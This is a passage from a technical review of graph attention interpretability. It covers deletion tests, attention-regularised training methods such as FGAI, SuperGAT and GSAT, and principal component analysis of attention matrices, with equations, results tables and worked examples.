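$$e_{ij} = a^\top\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(W_t h_i + W_s h_j + W_e b_{ij}\right)$$

$b_{ij}$ contains the susceptance, conductance and thermal limit, so they directly affect the attention weights. Even a network with random parameters would probably produce weights that correlate with some of them, though with arbitrary signs. Comparing the trained network with an untrained copy, as Bini and colleagues did, would help here too.

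The formula also gives some support for using attention weights as explanations, because the message $W_s h_j$ doesn't include the branch's properties. Apart from a few summaries among the node features, such as the total admittance around a bus, the model can use those properties only in the attention score. If its accuracy depends on knowing the individual branches, it must therefore depend on the attention weights as a whole. This doesn't establish that the branch with the largest weight matters most, which would require intervening on the model. Ezeakunne and colleagues write that attention weights do not by themselves establish causal influence, and they offer the correlations as supporting evidence.

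### Removing regions from a picture

A clear result in favour of attention comes from *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (Behrad, Tuytelaars and Wagemans, 2026), which describes a model trained to recognise how a photograph is composed, for example around a single centred shape or by the rule of thirds. One network divides the photograph into seven regions, such as a person or a stretch of sky. The regions become the nodes of a graph, a GAT computes how they relate, and a final network classifies the composition using 24 categories.

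They scored each region by the sum of the weights on its outgoing edges, which is the total attention the regions give it. (The formula in their supplement, taken literally, adds up the weights that a region gives to others. Softmax makes that sum 1 for every region, so it could not have produced a ranking.)

Behrad and colleagues removed the regions of each test photograph one at a time by replacing their vectors with zeros. They did this from the highest score down, from the lowest score up, and in random order, and tracked how far the probability of the originally predicted categories fell. Plotting the average fall against the share of regions removed gives one curve for each order. The area between the highest-first and random curves was 0.1449, and the area between the random and lowest-first curves was 0.1040. As expected, the probability fell most overall with highest-first removal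 and least with lowest-first removal.

The clearest evidence comes from the first removal. Taking out the top-scoring region lowered the probability by 0.180 on average, compared with 0.037 for a random region. A random choice picks the top region one time in seven, so the average drops for the other six add up to 7 × 0.037 − 0.180 = 0.079, or about 0.013 each. By this estimate, removing the top region lowers the probability almost fourteen times as much as removing one of the others does on average. The model also reached an F1 score of 73.8% with only the three highest-scoring regions, compared with 36.9% with the three lowest and 80.4% with all seven.

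This is good evidence that the most attended regions matter to this model, but weaker evidence about attention edges, because the final network receives the region vectors directly as well as the GAT's output. Zeroing a region's vector removes it from both routes, and most of the damage could come from the direct one. Behrad and colleagues compared the attention ranking only with a random order and its own reverse. Ranking the regions by size might have worked too, since the main subject of a photograph is often large. They also report that the attention ranking usually matches the order in which people look at the regions in eye-tracking data. That match is evidence of plausibility, and they judged it by inspecting examples.

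The result also does not carry over to every model of this design. When Behrad and colleagues trained the model to predict an overall composition score for paintings, the attention weights were nearly equal, and they did not run a removal test for that task. The weights were also nearly equal when they added features from DINOv2, a large image network, and fine-tuned it. That version reached an F1 score of 86.9% on photographs, making it more accurate than the model whose attention was more informative.

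### Choosing neighbours for 500 feeders

An experiment by Campagne and colleagues on British electricity data suggests that nearly equal weights can still be useful for ranking edges. The experiment, part of their 2026 protocol, uses 500 low-voltage feeders, the cables that supply small groups of customers, with about ten days of half-hourly readings for training and evaluation. The graph links each feeder to the five most similar ones and to any whose own five include it. This gives about ten incoming neighbours per feeder and 4,712 distinct directed edges.

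Campagne and colleagues trained a GATv2 on this graph and scored each edge by its attention weight, averaged over 145 forecasts from the test period. To see how evenly the model spread its attention, they computed the entropy of the weights entering each node and divided it by the highest value it could have:

$$\frac{-\sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}}{\ln d_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the node's in-degree. The ratio is 1 if all the weights are equal and 0 if one neighbour gets all the weight. Over the 500 feeders it averaged 0.989, 0.990 and 0.991 in three training runs. The weights had a correlation of 0.94 with $1/d_i$, so a single ranking of all the edges would mostly have reflected in-degree.

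They therefore ranked each edge only against the others entering the same feeder. They then made three versions of the graph by keeping the highest-ranked edges, the lowest-ranked edges, or a random selection, with the same share kept at every feeder. The three versions have the same in-degrees and differ only in which neighbours remain.

The next step is easy to overlook. The GATv2 supplied the ranking but made none of the forecasts in the test. For these, Campagne and colleagues fitted a separate small neural network to each feeder, using that feeder's own data plus the plain average of the features of its remaining neighbours. With no neighbours, the normalised error was 0.8956. With all of them, it was 0.8763. These are the errors in between, where lower is better:

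| Incoming edges kept | Highest attention | Random | Lowest attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.8768 | 0.8835 | 0.8912 |
| A quarter | 0.8862 | 0.8938 | 0.9079 |
| A tenth | 0.8931 | 0.9031 | 0.9218 |

Using all the neighbours reduces the error by 0.0193. The half with the highest attention keeps 97% of that reduction, a random half 63%, and the half with the lowest attention 23%. This order is the same in every row. The gaps of 0.0067 and 0.0077 are larger than the spread between training runs, which was at most 0.0033.

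When only a tenth of the edges are kept, often a single neighbour per feeder, models using random or lowest-ranked edges do worse than a model with no neighbours. One feeder's recent load is a noisy input, and a small network trained on few days can easily fit the noise.

To measure how much of the benefit depends on having the right neighbours, Campagne and colleagues swapped the ends of edges at random, which gave each feeder the same number of neighbours as before but made them arbitrary. The error was then 0.8816, so arbitrary neighbours provide almost three quarters of the improvement. Averaging over many feeders seems to help regardless of which feeders they are, perhaps because it brings out their shared daily pattern. The attention ranking accounts for a smaller, additional difference.

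That difference disappeared when Campagne and colleagues trained GraphSAGE, a graph network without attention, from scratch on each of the three quarter-size graphs. Its errors were 0.7811 with the highest-ranked edges, 0.7790 with the random ones and 0.7817 with the lowest-ranked ones. The largest gap, 0.0027, is about the size of the variation between training runs (0.0020), so the three graphs are effectively tied.

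Replacing GraphSAGE's true neighbours with arbitrary ones on the complete graph worsened its score by 0.0178, which is 93% of the gain from having edges. It apparently needs feeders that resemble the target, but any quarter of them is enough. A network that learns one shared rule from all 500 feeders can also get more useful information from a poor neighbour than 500 separate networks that each see only a few days of data.

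The feeder experiment therefore supports the limited claim that GATv2 attention can pick out neighbours whose data help a simple forecaster. It does not establish that the GATv2 relied on those neighbours for its own forecasts. The experiment resembles one in which Wiegreffe and Pinter used frozen attention weights to guide a simpler text model. The ranking uses attention from the test period, so it is not yet a method for choosing edges in advance. The experiment also omits an obvious comparison, which is to rank each feeder's neighbours by the similarity measure used to build the graph. That ranking might do just as well without any attention.

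### How nearly equal weights can rank neighbours

Attention weights can still differ noticeably when their entropy ratio is 0.99. Suppose a feeder has ten neighbours, five with a weight of 0.12 and five with 0.08. The entropy of these weights is 2.282 and the maximum is ln 10 = 2.303, so the ratio is 0.991. This is as high as the ratio in the feeder experiment, even though the larger weights are 50% larger than the smaller ones.

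A ranking uses only the order of the weights, so a small difference is enough if it is consistent. Averaging over 145 forecasts helps separate consistent differences from random ones. If a neighbour's weight varies randomly by 0.02 between forecasts, and these fluctuations are independent, averaging shrinks them to less than 0.002, while a lasting advantage of 0.02 stays the same size. Successive forecasts are not really independent, so averaging still reduces the fluctuations, but by less.

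The order of the weights has little effect on the GATv2's output. Replacing the ten weights with 0.1 each would move only a tenth of the total weight from some neighbours to others, so the layer's output would shift by at most a tenth of the distance between the two most different messages. The layer is therefore close to a plain average, and its weights may reflect which neighbours are informative while having little influence on the forecast.

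The effect of deleting an edge from this layer would depend mainly on the messages. Weights of 0.12 and 0.08 alone would make the effects differ by a factor of about 1.6, and the distance between message and output can easily vary more than that among ten feeders. If the GATv2 gives higher weights to neighbours that resemble the target and one another, their messages will lie close to the average, and deleting one of them may change the forecast less than deleting an outlier with a lower weight. The ranking would then be useful to another model even though it misranked the edges' effects on the GATv2's own forecast. Deleting edges from the GATv2 without retraining it would show whether this happens.

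### What removal does to the input

Deleting parts of the input from a trained model has its own flaw, because the model may never have been trained on inputs with those parts missing. None of the training photographs had an empty region, and when Behrad and colleagues zero one, it stays in the graph, still receives a weight and contributes an empty message. With all seven regions zeroed, the probability of the original categories fell by only about 0.40, because constants learned in training still produce an output. The model therefore gives a fairly confident answer even when all the image information is gone. Part of the fall in probability after a removal may thus come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of information.

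Comparing with a random order helps because every order has the same number of empty regions after each step. It is only a partial remedy, because blanking a region that the others attend to heavily may disturb the computation more, even if that region's content was of little use.

Removing edges from a graph causes a similar problem. Suppose each neighbour's message contains independent noise of the same size. Averaging over ten neighbours reduces the noise to about a third of that size, and a model trained only on nodes with ten neighbours learns how heavily to rely on the average at that noise level. If only one neighbour is left, the noise roughly triples, but the model relies on the result as heavily as before. Its error would rise even if the nine removed neighbours had provided no specific information. A deletion test should therefore always compare selections of the same size at the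 same node, as the feeder experiment does.

Retraining removes the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because each new model learns from the kind of graph on which it will be tested. Campagne and colleagues fitted new models to every pruned graph, so unfamiliar inputs cannot explain their results. But a retrained model can learn to get the same information from the remaining edges, so the three GraphSAGE networks could have tied even if the original model depended heavily on a few edges. Retraining therefore measures how replaceable an edge is, whereas deletion without retraining measures how much a particular trained model depends on it, with some distortion from the unfamiliar input.

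A model trained on graphs with missing edges largely avoids this trade-off. Ezeakunne and colleagues trained theirs on grids with up to two branches out of service, so a grid with one branch missing is an ordinary input. Without retraining, they could remove each branch in turn and check whether removing those with the largest attention weights changes the predictions most. Removing a branch also changes the correct answer, but a conventional solver can compute the new one. The test would therefore show whether the heavily weighted branches matter to the model and whether they matter to the grid.

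## Can a model be trained so that its attention explains it better?

Ordinary training adjusts attention weights only to improve predictions, so any value they have as an explanation is a by-product. Several research groups have added terms to the training objective to make the weights more stable, tie them to the edges of the graph, or make them more selective. These terms mostly have the intended effect, but there is much less evidence that the resulting weights reflect what the model relies on.

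### Weights that move while the prediction stays put

Suppose a node has two neighbours with attention weights of 0.52 and 0.48. If a slight change in the features shifts the difference between their raw scores by 0.2, the weights can become 0.47 and 0.53. The other neighbour now ranks first, but the layer's output moves by only 5% of the distance between the two messages. If the messages are similar, the prediction hardly changes. Rankings based on nearly equal weights, like those Li and colleagues found on citation networks, are therefore especially fragile. Adding an edge also lowers the weight of every other edge into the same node.

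A new random seed can change the attention weights more, since it changes every parameter. Wiegreffe and Pinter had already shown, by adversarially training a text model, that similar predictions can come with quite different weights. For graphs, there is some evidence in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* by Miao, Liu and Li (2022). They trained a model with ordinary, non-random edge weights from ten seeds and measured how well the weights identified the known relevant edges. On three artificial datasets, the average AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.66, with a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.12 between seeds. But accuracy also varied by 8 to 10 percentage points, so the models differed in more than their edge weights.

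Attention weights can be stable without being faithful. If a model always gives each of a node's $d$ neighbours a weight of $1/d$, changing the features doesn't change the weights, but the weights don't distinguish between the neighbours. And if a change in the input makes a model rely on different edges, a faithful explanation has to change too.

### FGAI: stability as a training goal

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, start from a trained GAT with weights $w$ and train replacement weights $\tilde w$, which they call Faithful Graph Attention-based Interpretation, or FGAI. Their definition uses the top-$k$ overlap $V_k$, which is the share of the $k$ largest entries that two sets of weights have in common, and a distance $D$ between two predictions $y$. It sets four conditions for every node:

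- The new weights keep most of the original top neighbours: $V_{k_1}(\tilde w, w) \ge \beta_1$.
- Noise $\rho$ up to a size $R_1$ leaves most of the new top neighbours in place: $V_{k_2}(\tilde w, \tilde w + \rho) \ge \beta_2$.
- The new prediction is close to the original one: $D(y(\tilde w), y(w)) \le \alpha_1$.
- Noise $\delta$ up to a size $R_2$ hardly changes the new prediction: $D(y(\tilde w), y(\tilde w + \delta)) \le \alpha_2$.

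The training objective turns these conditions into four terms, averaged over the nodes:

$$\min_{\tilde w}\; D(y(\tilde w), y(w)) + \lambda_1 L_{k_1}(w, \tilde w) + \lambda_2 \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le R} D(y(\tilde w), y(\tilde w + \delta)) + \lambda_3 \max_{\lVert\rho\rVert \le R} L_{k_2}(\tilde w, \tilde w + \rho)$$

Training uses $L_k$ in place of the overlap because a count of shared entries has no useful gradient. $L_k$ is the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of weights over the top $k$ entries of each, divided by $2k$. Each training step first searches for the most damaging noise within the bound and then adjusts $\tilde w$ to withstand it.

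Hu and colleagues add the noise directly to the attention weights, reasoning that any disturbance of the graph eventually affects them. But a change in a node's features also changes the node's message, an effect that noise on the weights does not reproduce.

As written, the last term does nothing during training to widen the gaps between weights, because the new weights $\tilde w$ appear on both sides of the difference and cancel, leaving only $\rho$. One of the paper's experiments fits this. When Hu and colleagues dropped the term from a GAT on a network of Amazon photo products, the F1 score went from 0.867 to 0.862, and the attention was no less stable. But in a graph transformer, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.78 when they dropped it, so the code may differ from the formula, or the training runs may vary.

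Another limitation of FGAI is that its condition on the original top neighbours trains it to copy the original GAT's ranking, even if that ranking is unfaithful.

To test stability, Hu and colleagues added 20 new nodes to each graph, linked them to it at random, and chose their features to do as much damage as possible. The table gives F1 scores before and after this attack. It also gives the change in the attention weights, measured as a Jensen-Shannon divergence divided by the number of edges, in units of $10^{-7}$:

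| Dataset | F1, GAT | F1, FGAI | Attention change, GAT | Attention change, FGAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, photo products | 0.82 → 0.24 | 0.87 → 0.86 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| Amazon, computers | 0.77 → 0.37 | 0.82 → 0.82 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Co-authors, computer science | 0.90 → 0.63 | 0.90 → 0.89 | 22.9 | 5.2 |
| Co-authors, physics | 0.95 → 0.73 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| Arxiv | 0.68 → 0.07 | 0.68 → 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

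FGAI is clearly more robust than the plain GAT. But the GAT's predictions collapsed along with its attention weights, so these results don't show that the weights can change while the prediction stays the same. On Arxiv, the GAT's attention changed barely more than FGAI's, but its predictions became almost useless. The experiments also average over five seeds without comparing the weights between seeds.

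Stable attention is easy to get if accuracy doesn't matter. On the photo products, a GAT with layer normalisation (which rescales the vectors inside the network) had an attention change of 1.45, about the same as FGAI's, but its F1 score was only 0.44 even before the attack.

Hu and colleagues also ran a deletion test, removing up to half of a graph's edges and tracking how many of the originally correct predictions stayed correct. On the intact photo network, the share fell with a slope of 1.28 when they removed the GAT's highest-weighted edges first and 0.38 when they started with its lowest-weighted edges. For FGAI, the slopes were 1.21 and 0.26. On both co-author networks, the gap between the two slopes was smaller for FGAI than for the GAT. After the attack, FGAI's slopes on the photo network were 1.15 and 0.20, whereas removing the GAT's lowest-weighted edges improved its predictions.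 FGAI therefore seems to protect its ranking of edges from attack more than it improves that ranking on an intact graph.

Even the good slopes are hard to interpret, because the test appears to rank edges across the whole graph, which places the edges of nodes with few neighbours near the top. Removing those edges first can leave such nodes with no neighbours, so weights of $1/d$, where $d$ is a node's number of neighbours, might pass the same test.

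### SuperGAT: rewarding scores that predict edges

Kim and Oh (2022), in *How to Find Your Friendly Neighborhood*, use the graph itself to supervise attention. Their model, SuperGAT, converts a score for a pair of nodes into a probability $\phi_{ij}$ that an edge links them. In each layer, an extra loss compares these probabilities with the real edges $E$ and a random sample $E^-$ of unlinked pairs:

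$$\mathcal{L}_E = -\frac{1}{|E \cup E^-|}\Big(\sum_{(j,i) \in E} \log \phi_{ij} + \sum_{(j,i) \in E^-} \log(1 - \phi_{ij})\Big)$$

Training adds this loss, multiplied by $\lambda_E$, to the usual loss for the node labels. The added loss falls as linked pairs score higher and unlinked pairs score lower. This could help on a noisy graph, because the model may give a link a low probability, and hence a low attention weight, if the two nodes have features that rarely occur together across an edge.

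However, attention only distributes weight among a node's neighbours, all of which are linked to it. The extra loss pushes all their scores up, and the softmax cancels any rise they share. The loss does not depend on which neighbour the prediction needs. Kim and Oh's results suggest that the two goals compete. As $\lambda_E$ increased, the scores predicted edges better, but node classification got worse on three of four datasets and, at the highest setting, on the fourth.

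At moderate settings, SuperGAT can be more accurate than a GAT. One variant, which multiplies the GAT's raw score by the edge probability, raised accuracy from 83.0% to 84.3% on Cora and from 79.0% to 81.7% on Pubmed, but lowered the F1 score on protein graphs from 72.2% to 67.2%. Another variant, based on a dot product, raised the F1 score on protein graphs from 72.2% to 74.4% but lowered accuracy on the Amazon photo network from 91.8% to 86.8%. Kim and Oh recommend choosing the variant based on the graph's average degree and how often linked nodes share a label.

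The SuperGAT paper judged the attention of ordinary GATs by whether it favoured neighbours with the same label. This tests whether attention reflects a property of the dataset, not whether it is faithful to how the model makes its predictions. Shin and colleagues measured faithfulness on Cora and found that SuperGAT's attention was no better than GATv2's at ranking edges by their effect on the prediction. Supervising the attention scores with edges was evidently not enough to make them more faithful.

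### GSAT: making certainty expensive

Miao and colleagues' own method, Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT), gives each edge a probability $p_e$ between 0 and 1. These probabilities don't have to sum to 1 at a node, so they are not attention weights in the GAT's sense. Dropping that constraint removes the dependence on in-degree. Each edge has a single probability that applies in every layer, so there is no need to combine layers and heads.

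During training, GSAT keeps each edge at random with its probability $p_e$ and predicts the label from what remains. A penalty on the edges joins the usual classification loss:

$$\beta \sum_{e}\left[\,p_e \log\frac{p_e}{r} + (1-p_e)\log\frac{1-p_e}{1-r}\,\right]$$

With the default $r = 0.7$, the penalty on an edge (before multiplying by $\beta$) is zero at $p_e = 0.7$, 0.36 at $p_e = 1$, and 1.20 at $p_e = 0$. The penalty therefore favors leaving edges uncertain. Raising an edge's probability to 1 lowers the total loss only if always including that edge improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty, so the edges with probabilities closest to 1 serve as the explanation.

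This design should make the explanations somewhat faithful, because the classifier can't depend heavily on an edge that is missing 30% of the time. Missing edges are also normal inputs for the classifier, so deletion tests on the model are fairer.

The formal guarantee is narrower. Miao and colleagues prove that the true pattern is an optimal solution if the label is an invertible function of that pattern plus independent noise. Invertibility means that different patterns can't produce the same label, but the paper notes that several chemical groups can each make a molecule soluble. GSAT also computes the probabilities from the complete graph, so in principle it could predict the label from that graph and encode it in the choice of edges to keep. The kept edges would then not be the evidence on which the prediction was originally based.

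On molecules that may cause mutations, GSAT's scores identified the edges known to be relevant with an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.62 for GNNExplainer. Both the randomness and the penalty were necessary. On one artificial dataset, the AUROC was 0.80 with both, 0.66 without the penalty, 0.60 without the randomness and 0.63 with neither.

Another result shows why these figures don't establish faithfulness. In the Spurious-Motif dataset, a small pattern determines which of three labels a graph has, but in the training data the rest of the graph usually matches the label too. When this correlation was strongest, GSAT trained from scratch reached an AUROC of 0.72 and classified 44% of the test graphs correctly. A version fine-tuned from an existing model reached an AUROC of 0.84 but classified only 40% correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing. Its scores picked out the right pattern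 but most of its predictions were wrong, so it can't have been using that pattern properly.

### What the classifier does with the scores

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, trace part of the gap to how such models use their scores. If a score is the probability of keeping an edge, the model should average its predictions over many randomly sampled subgraphs. Existing methods instead give the classifier a single graph with the probabilities as edge weights.

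The two calculations can differ even in a linear network with two layers. Suppose an undirected edge has a probability of 0.5, and a message crosses it and comes back. Random sampling includes the edge half the time, so the message returns with an average strength of 0.5, whereas the soft graph multiplies the message by 0.5 on each crossing, so it returns with a strength of 0.25. Chen and colleagues argue that this error also distorts the training of the scores.

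They then replaced GSAT's scores with random ones of the same mean and spread and measured how much the predictions changed, a test similar to Jain and Wallace's shuffling test. On two datasets, GSAT's predictions changed only a third to a half as much as those of a simulation that averaged over sampled subgraphs. The scores therefore influenced the predictions less than an explanation should.

Chen and colleagues' model, GMT, samples subgraphs during training and then fits a new classifier to the finished scores. On Spurious-Motif with the strongest correlation, it raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.73 and accuracy from 45% to 56%. The 0.65 comes from their rerun of GSAT; Miao and colleagues had reported 0.72. On the mutation data and another artificial dataset, the rerun agreed with the original to within 0.01. In *MetaGMT*, Bhattacharya, Shankar and colleagues (2025) write that GMT can still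 base its explanations on spurious correlations, and they propose another training method to reduce this.

### Self-explaining models against random subgraphs

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) directly tested models of this kind in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*. One of the models they tested, GISST, is closely related to GAT, SuperGAT and GSAT, which they did not test. GISST learns a score for every edge under a penalty that favours small explanations. For each graph, they ran the model on the explanation alone and on the graph without the explanation, then repeated both runs using a random subgraph of equal size in place of the explanation.

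On molecules labelled by whether they pass from the blood into the brain, GISST was 87% accurate, but its explanations did no better than random subgraphs. Keeping only the explanation changed whether the prediction was correct for 29% of molecules, compared with 21% when keeping only a random subgraph. Removing the explanation changed it for 16%, compared with 20% when removing a random subgraph. The 29% figure varied a lot between runs, so GISST may not be worse than random here. On an artificial dataset with planted patterns, keeping only the explanation changed whether the prediction was correct in 14% of cases, compared with 32% for a random subgraph, so GISST's faithfulness depends heavily on the task.

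A model that compares graphs with learned prototypes gave worse explanations on the same artificial data. It classified every graph correctly, but removing the subgraph it gave as an explanation affected 1% of cases, compared with 50% for a random subgraph.

Christiansen and colleagues also found that a faithfulness measure can mislead without a baseline. Another prototype model had a perfect unfaithfulness score of 0.00 on the mutation data, meaning that its explanations alone gave almost the same predicted probabilities as the complete graphs. But random subgraphs also scored 0.00, because the model's output hardly depended on which part of the molecule remained. The score was therefore no evidence that the model's explanations were faithful.

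### The cost of a more explainable model

GSAT can raise or lower a network's predictive performance. When Miao and colleagues added it to a stronger network called PNA, the AUROC for predicting whether molecules inhibit HIV rose from 78.9% to 80.2%, but accuracy on the version of Spurious-Motif with the strongest correlation fell from 61.4% to 57.0%.

All these methods need extra tuning, and some need much more computation. Hu and colleagues set FGAI's $\lambda$ values from 0.8 to 50 million, depending on the term and the dataset. On Arxiv, training FGAI took about 20 minutes, compared with 2 for a plain GAT, and used four times as much memory.

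Another drawback, which tuning can't remove, is that training for better explanations produces a different model. If a grid operator wants to know why its existing GAT made a particular forecast, FGAI or GSAT can only explain what a retrained model does. FGAI's predictions stay close to the original model's by design, and Miao and colleagues report that fine-tuning with GSAT almost never reduces accuracy, but two models can make the same forecast for different reasons. This problem goes away if the operator also uses the retrained model for its forecasts, although that model's attention weights still have to pass their own deletion test.

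## How is principal component analysis applied to a collection of attention matrices?

Deletion tests measure how much the edges matter to a prediction, while principal component analysis (PCA) describes how the attention weights change from one input to the next. PCA analyzes only the weights, so its results would be the same if the rest of the network did not use them.

### From matrices to a table

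The analyst picks one layer and one head and lists the edges in a fixed order. For the French regions on the spatial graph, the list has 40 entries, including each region's link to itself. Writing the weights in this order turns each attention matrix into a row of 40 numbers. Stacking the rows gives a table $X$ with one row for each of the $n$ samples and one column for each of the $E$ edges.

Next, the analyst subtracts each column's mean, which leaves only departures from the average attention matrix. A singular value decomposition then splits the centred table into three factors:

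$$X - \mathbf{1}\bar{x}^\top = U S V^\top$$

Here $\bar{x}$ holds the $E$ column means and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $n$ ones. Each column of $V$ is a principal component, a direction along which the samples vary, and is orthogonal to the other columns. Its entries are the loadings, one per edge. The diagonal matrix $S$ contains the singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, and $US$ contains each sample's component scores. The variance along component $k$ is $s_k^2/n$, and its share of the total variance is $s_k^2 / \sum_l s_l^2$.

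To interpret a component, the analyst reshapes it into a matrix by placing each loading at its edge's position. As a sample's score on the component rises, attention weights increase on edges with positive loadings and decrease on edges with negative loadings.

Conventions vary between papers. *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) puts the samples in columns, so its loadings are in $U$. *Structural Inference* (2025) puts the samples in rows but uses "principal components" for the columns of $US$, which are called component scores in this report.

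### A node with three neighbours

Suppose a node has neighbours A, B and C. In two winter samples their weights are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and in two summer samples they are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The means are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Subtracting them leaves (0.15, −0.15, 0) for winter and (−0.15, 0.15, 0) for summer. All four rows lie on one line, so there is only one component:

$$v_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, -1, 0)$$

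The winter samples have a component score of 0.15 × 0.707 + 0.15 × 0.707 = 0.212, and the summer samples have −0.212. Adding 0.212 times the component to the mean reproduces the winter weights exactly.

C has the largest weight in every sample, but its loading is zero because PCA captures only variation and C's weight is constant. A map of the loadings would leave out C, even though this neighbour supplies half the mixture all year, so the map needs the average attention matrix next to it.

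The sign of a component is arbitrary. The directions (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2 describe the same data with component scores of opposite sign, and software may return either one. An analyst who compares several training runs has to align the signs first.

When attention is nearly uniform, a component can account for a large share of a negligible total variance, which is apparent from the size of the component scores. The component here accounts for 100% of the variance, but it would still do so if the winter weights were 0.251, 0.249 and 0.5 and the summer weights were 0.249, 0.251 and 0.5. The component scores would then be only ±0.0014.

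### Why the loadings at each node sum to zero

In the example, the loadings 0.707, −0.707 and 0 add up to zero. The same is true at every receiving node and for every component with a nonzero singular value. To prove it, let $c_i$ be a column of $E$ numbers, with 1 for each edge into node $i$ and 0 for every other edge. The weights into node $i$ sum to 1 in every sample, and so do their means. Therefore

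$$X c_i = \mathbf{1}, \qquad \bar{x}^\top c_i = 1, \qquad (X - \mathbf{1}\bar{x}^\top)\,c_i = 0$$

The decomposition gives $v_k = (X - \mathbf{1}\bar{x}^\top)^\top u_k / s_k$, where $u_k$ is the $k$-th column of $U$. The sum of the loadings at node $i$ is then

$$c_i^\top v_k = \frac{u_k^\top (X - \mathbf{1}\bar{x}^\top)\,c_i}{s_k} = 0$$

A component therefore describes a shift of attention between a node's neighbours. It cannot show a node attending more to all its neighbours at once, and if a node has only two incoming edges, their loadings are always equal and opposite.

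The proof requires the edge list to contain every edge into the node, including the node's link to itself. If the analyst drops the self-links, all of a node's neighbours can have positive loadings, and the map no longer shows that the weight they gained came from the node itself.

PCA can show a shift in attention between two neighbours when only one neighbour's raw score has changed. If A's raw score falls by 1.39 (the logarithm of 4) from its winter value and the other two scores stay the same, the weights of A, B and C change from 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 to 0.14, 0.14 and 0.71. PCA on these two samples gives loadings of −0.76 for A, 0.13 for B and 0.64 for C. This looks like an exchange between A and C, although C's raw score didn't change. C gains more than B only because the softmax divides A's lost share in proportion to the weights the others already have.

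### How many components there can be

The sum at each receiving node removes one degree of freedom. These restrictions are independent of each other because every edge enters exactly one node, so $N$ receiving nodes leave $E - N$ directions in which the weights can vary. Centring also makes the rows of the table add up to zero, so $n$ samples supply at most $n - 1$ independent rows. The number of components is therefore at most

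$$\min(n - 1,\; E - N)$$

For the node with three neighbours, the limit is min(3, 2) = 2, but there is only one component because the four samples contain only two different rows. The French spatial graph allows 40 − 12 = 28 components, and adding more years of data does not raise this limit. For the 500 British feeders, the number of samples sets the limit, since 145 forecasts allow at most 144 components even though the graph has thousands of edges.

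The original GAT can have far fewer components than the general formula allows, because its receiving nodes cannot rank neighbours independently. In their *GraphToolbox* benchmark, Campagne and colleagues trained GATs on a graph that links every pair of regions except Grand Est and Nouvelle-Aquitaine. The other ten regions therefore have the same neighbourhood, and the GAT gave all ten the same weights to within 0.00000004 on every test day. The general formula allows 130 components for this graph, but the ten identical rows of the attention matrix together allow only 11 and the two other regions allow 10 each, so the limit is 31. On a map of such a component, the same shift in ten regions would look like ten separate results, although the model in effect computed it only once.

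### Nodes with few neighbours dominate

PCA finds the directions of largest variance, and attention weights vary most at nodes with few neighbours. Suppose all the weights at a node are equal, and then the raw scores of half its neighbours rise by 0.4 relative to the other half. With two neighbours, the weights move from 0.5 to 0.60 and 0.40. With twenty neighbours, they move from 0.05 to 0.060 and 0.040. The relative change is the same, but the sum of the squared changes is ten times as large at the node with two neighbours. The first component may therefore describe a few sparsely connected nodes at the periphery of the graph.

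Rescaling the weights before the decomposition changes which nodes dominate. The table shows the sum of the squared changes at each node after the same change in raw scores, where $d$ is the number of neighbours:

| Number entered for each edge | Node with 2 neighbours | Node with 20 neighbours | Loadings at a node sum to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight $\alpha$ | 0.019 | 0.002 | Yes |
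| $d\alpha - 1$ | 0.078 | 0.779 | Yes |
| $\sqrt{d}\,\alpha$ | 0.039 | 0.039 | Yes |
| $\sqrt{\alpha}$ | 0.010 | 0.010 | No |
| Centred logarithm of $\alpha$ | 0.080 | 0.800 | Yes |

Campagne and colleagues use the second version in *GraphToolbox* to map and compare weights, though not for PCA. It expresses each weight as a relative deviation from the uniform weight $1/d$, so a value of 0.2 means 20% above an equal share. In a PCA, this version gives every edge the same influence, so nodes with many edges dominate. Multiplying by $\sqrt{d}$ instead gives every node the same influence. The choice depends on whether the analyst wants to describe typical edges or typical nodes. A component that appears under only one scaling reflects the scaling as much as the model.

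Scaling can't help at a node with a single incoming edge, because that edge's weight is always 1. On the French spatial graph, four regions have only one neighbour. Their weights can still vary because each region also attends to itself. But if the analyst removes the self-links and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, as Campagne and colleagues did for their map, these four regions contribute no variance, and the limit on the number of components falls from 28 to 16.

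Many PCA tutorials recommend dividing every column by its standard deviation. *Structural Inference* does this for a quantity measured at each attention head of a small language model, so that heads with large values don't dominate. This is riskier for attention weights. In the example with A, B and C, C's standard deviation is zero, so we can't divide by it. If an edge's weight barely varies, scaling would give it the same variance as one that changes with every season, even if that small variation is only noise. The loadings would also no longer sum to zero at each node, which makes them harder to read as shifts in attention.

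### Logarithms of ratios

Weights that sum to 1 are compositional data, which Graffelman (2023), in *Log-ratio Principal Analysis*, defines as lists of positive parts with a constant total. The fixed total distorts correlations, because one part can only grow if others shrink. *Compositional Data and Log-ratio Analysis* (2017) gives an example with four fatty acids measured as shares of their total. Two of them have a correlation of 0.357. Removing one of the other two acids and rescaling the remaining three to sum to 1 changes that correlation to −0.139.

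Dropping the self-links and rescaling the remaining attention weights makes the same kind of change. This can change the components, because PCA depends on how the columns vary together. The ratio between two neighbours' weights stays the same. In the first GAT example, A's weight fell when the region's link to itself was added, but it was still 2.72 times B's.

The usual remedy is the centred log-ratio, which takes the logarithm of each weight and subtracts the average logarithm at the same node. For attention weights this has a simple meaning. The softmax makes $\ln \alpha_{ij}$ equal to the raw score $e_{ij}$ minus a term that is the same for all of node $i$'s neighbours. Subtracting the average removes that term:

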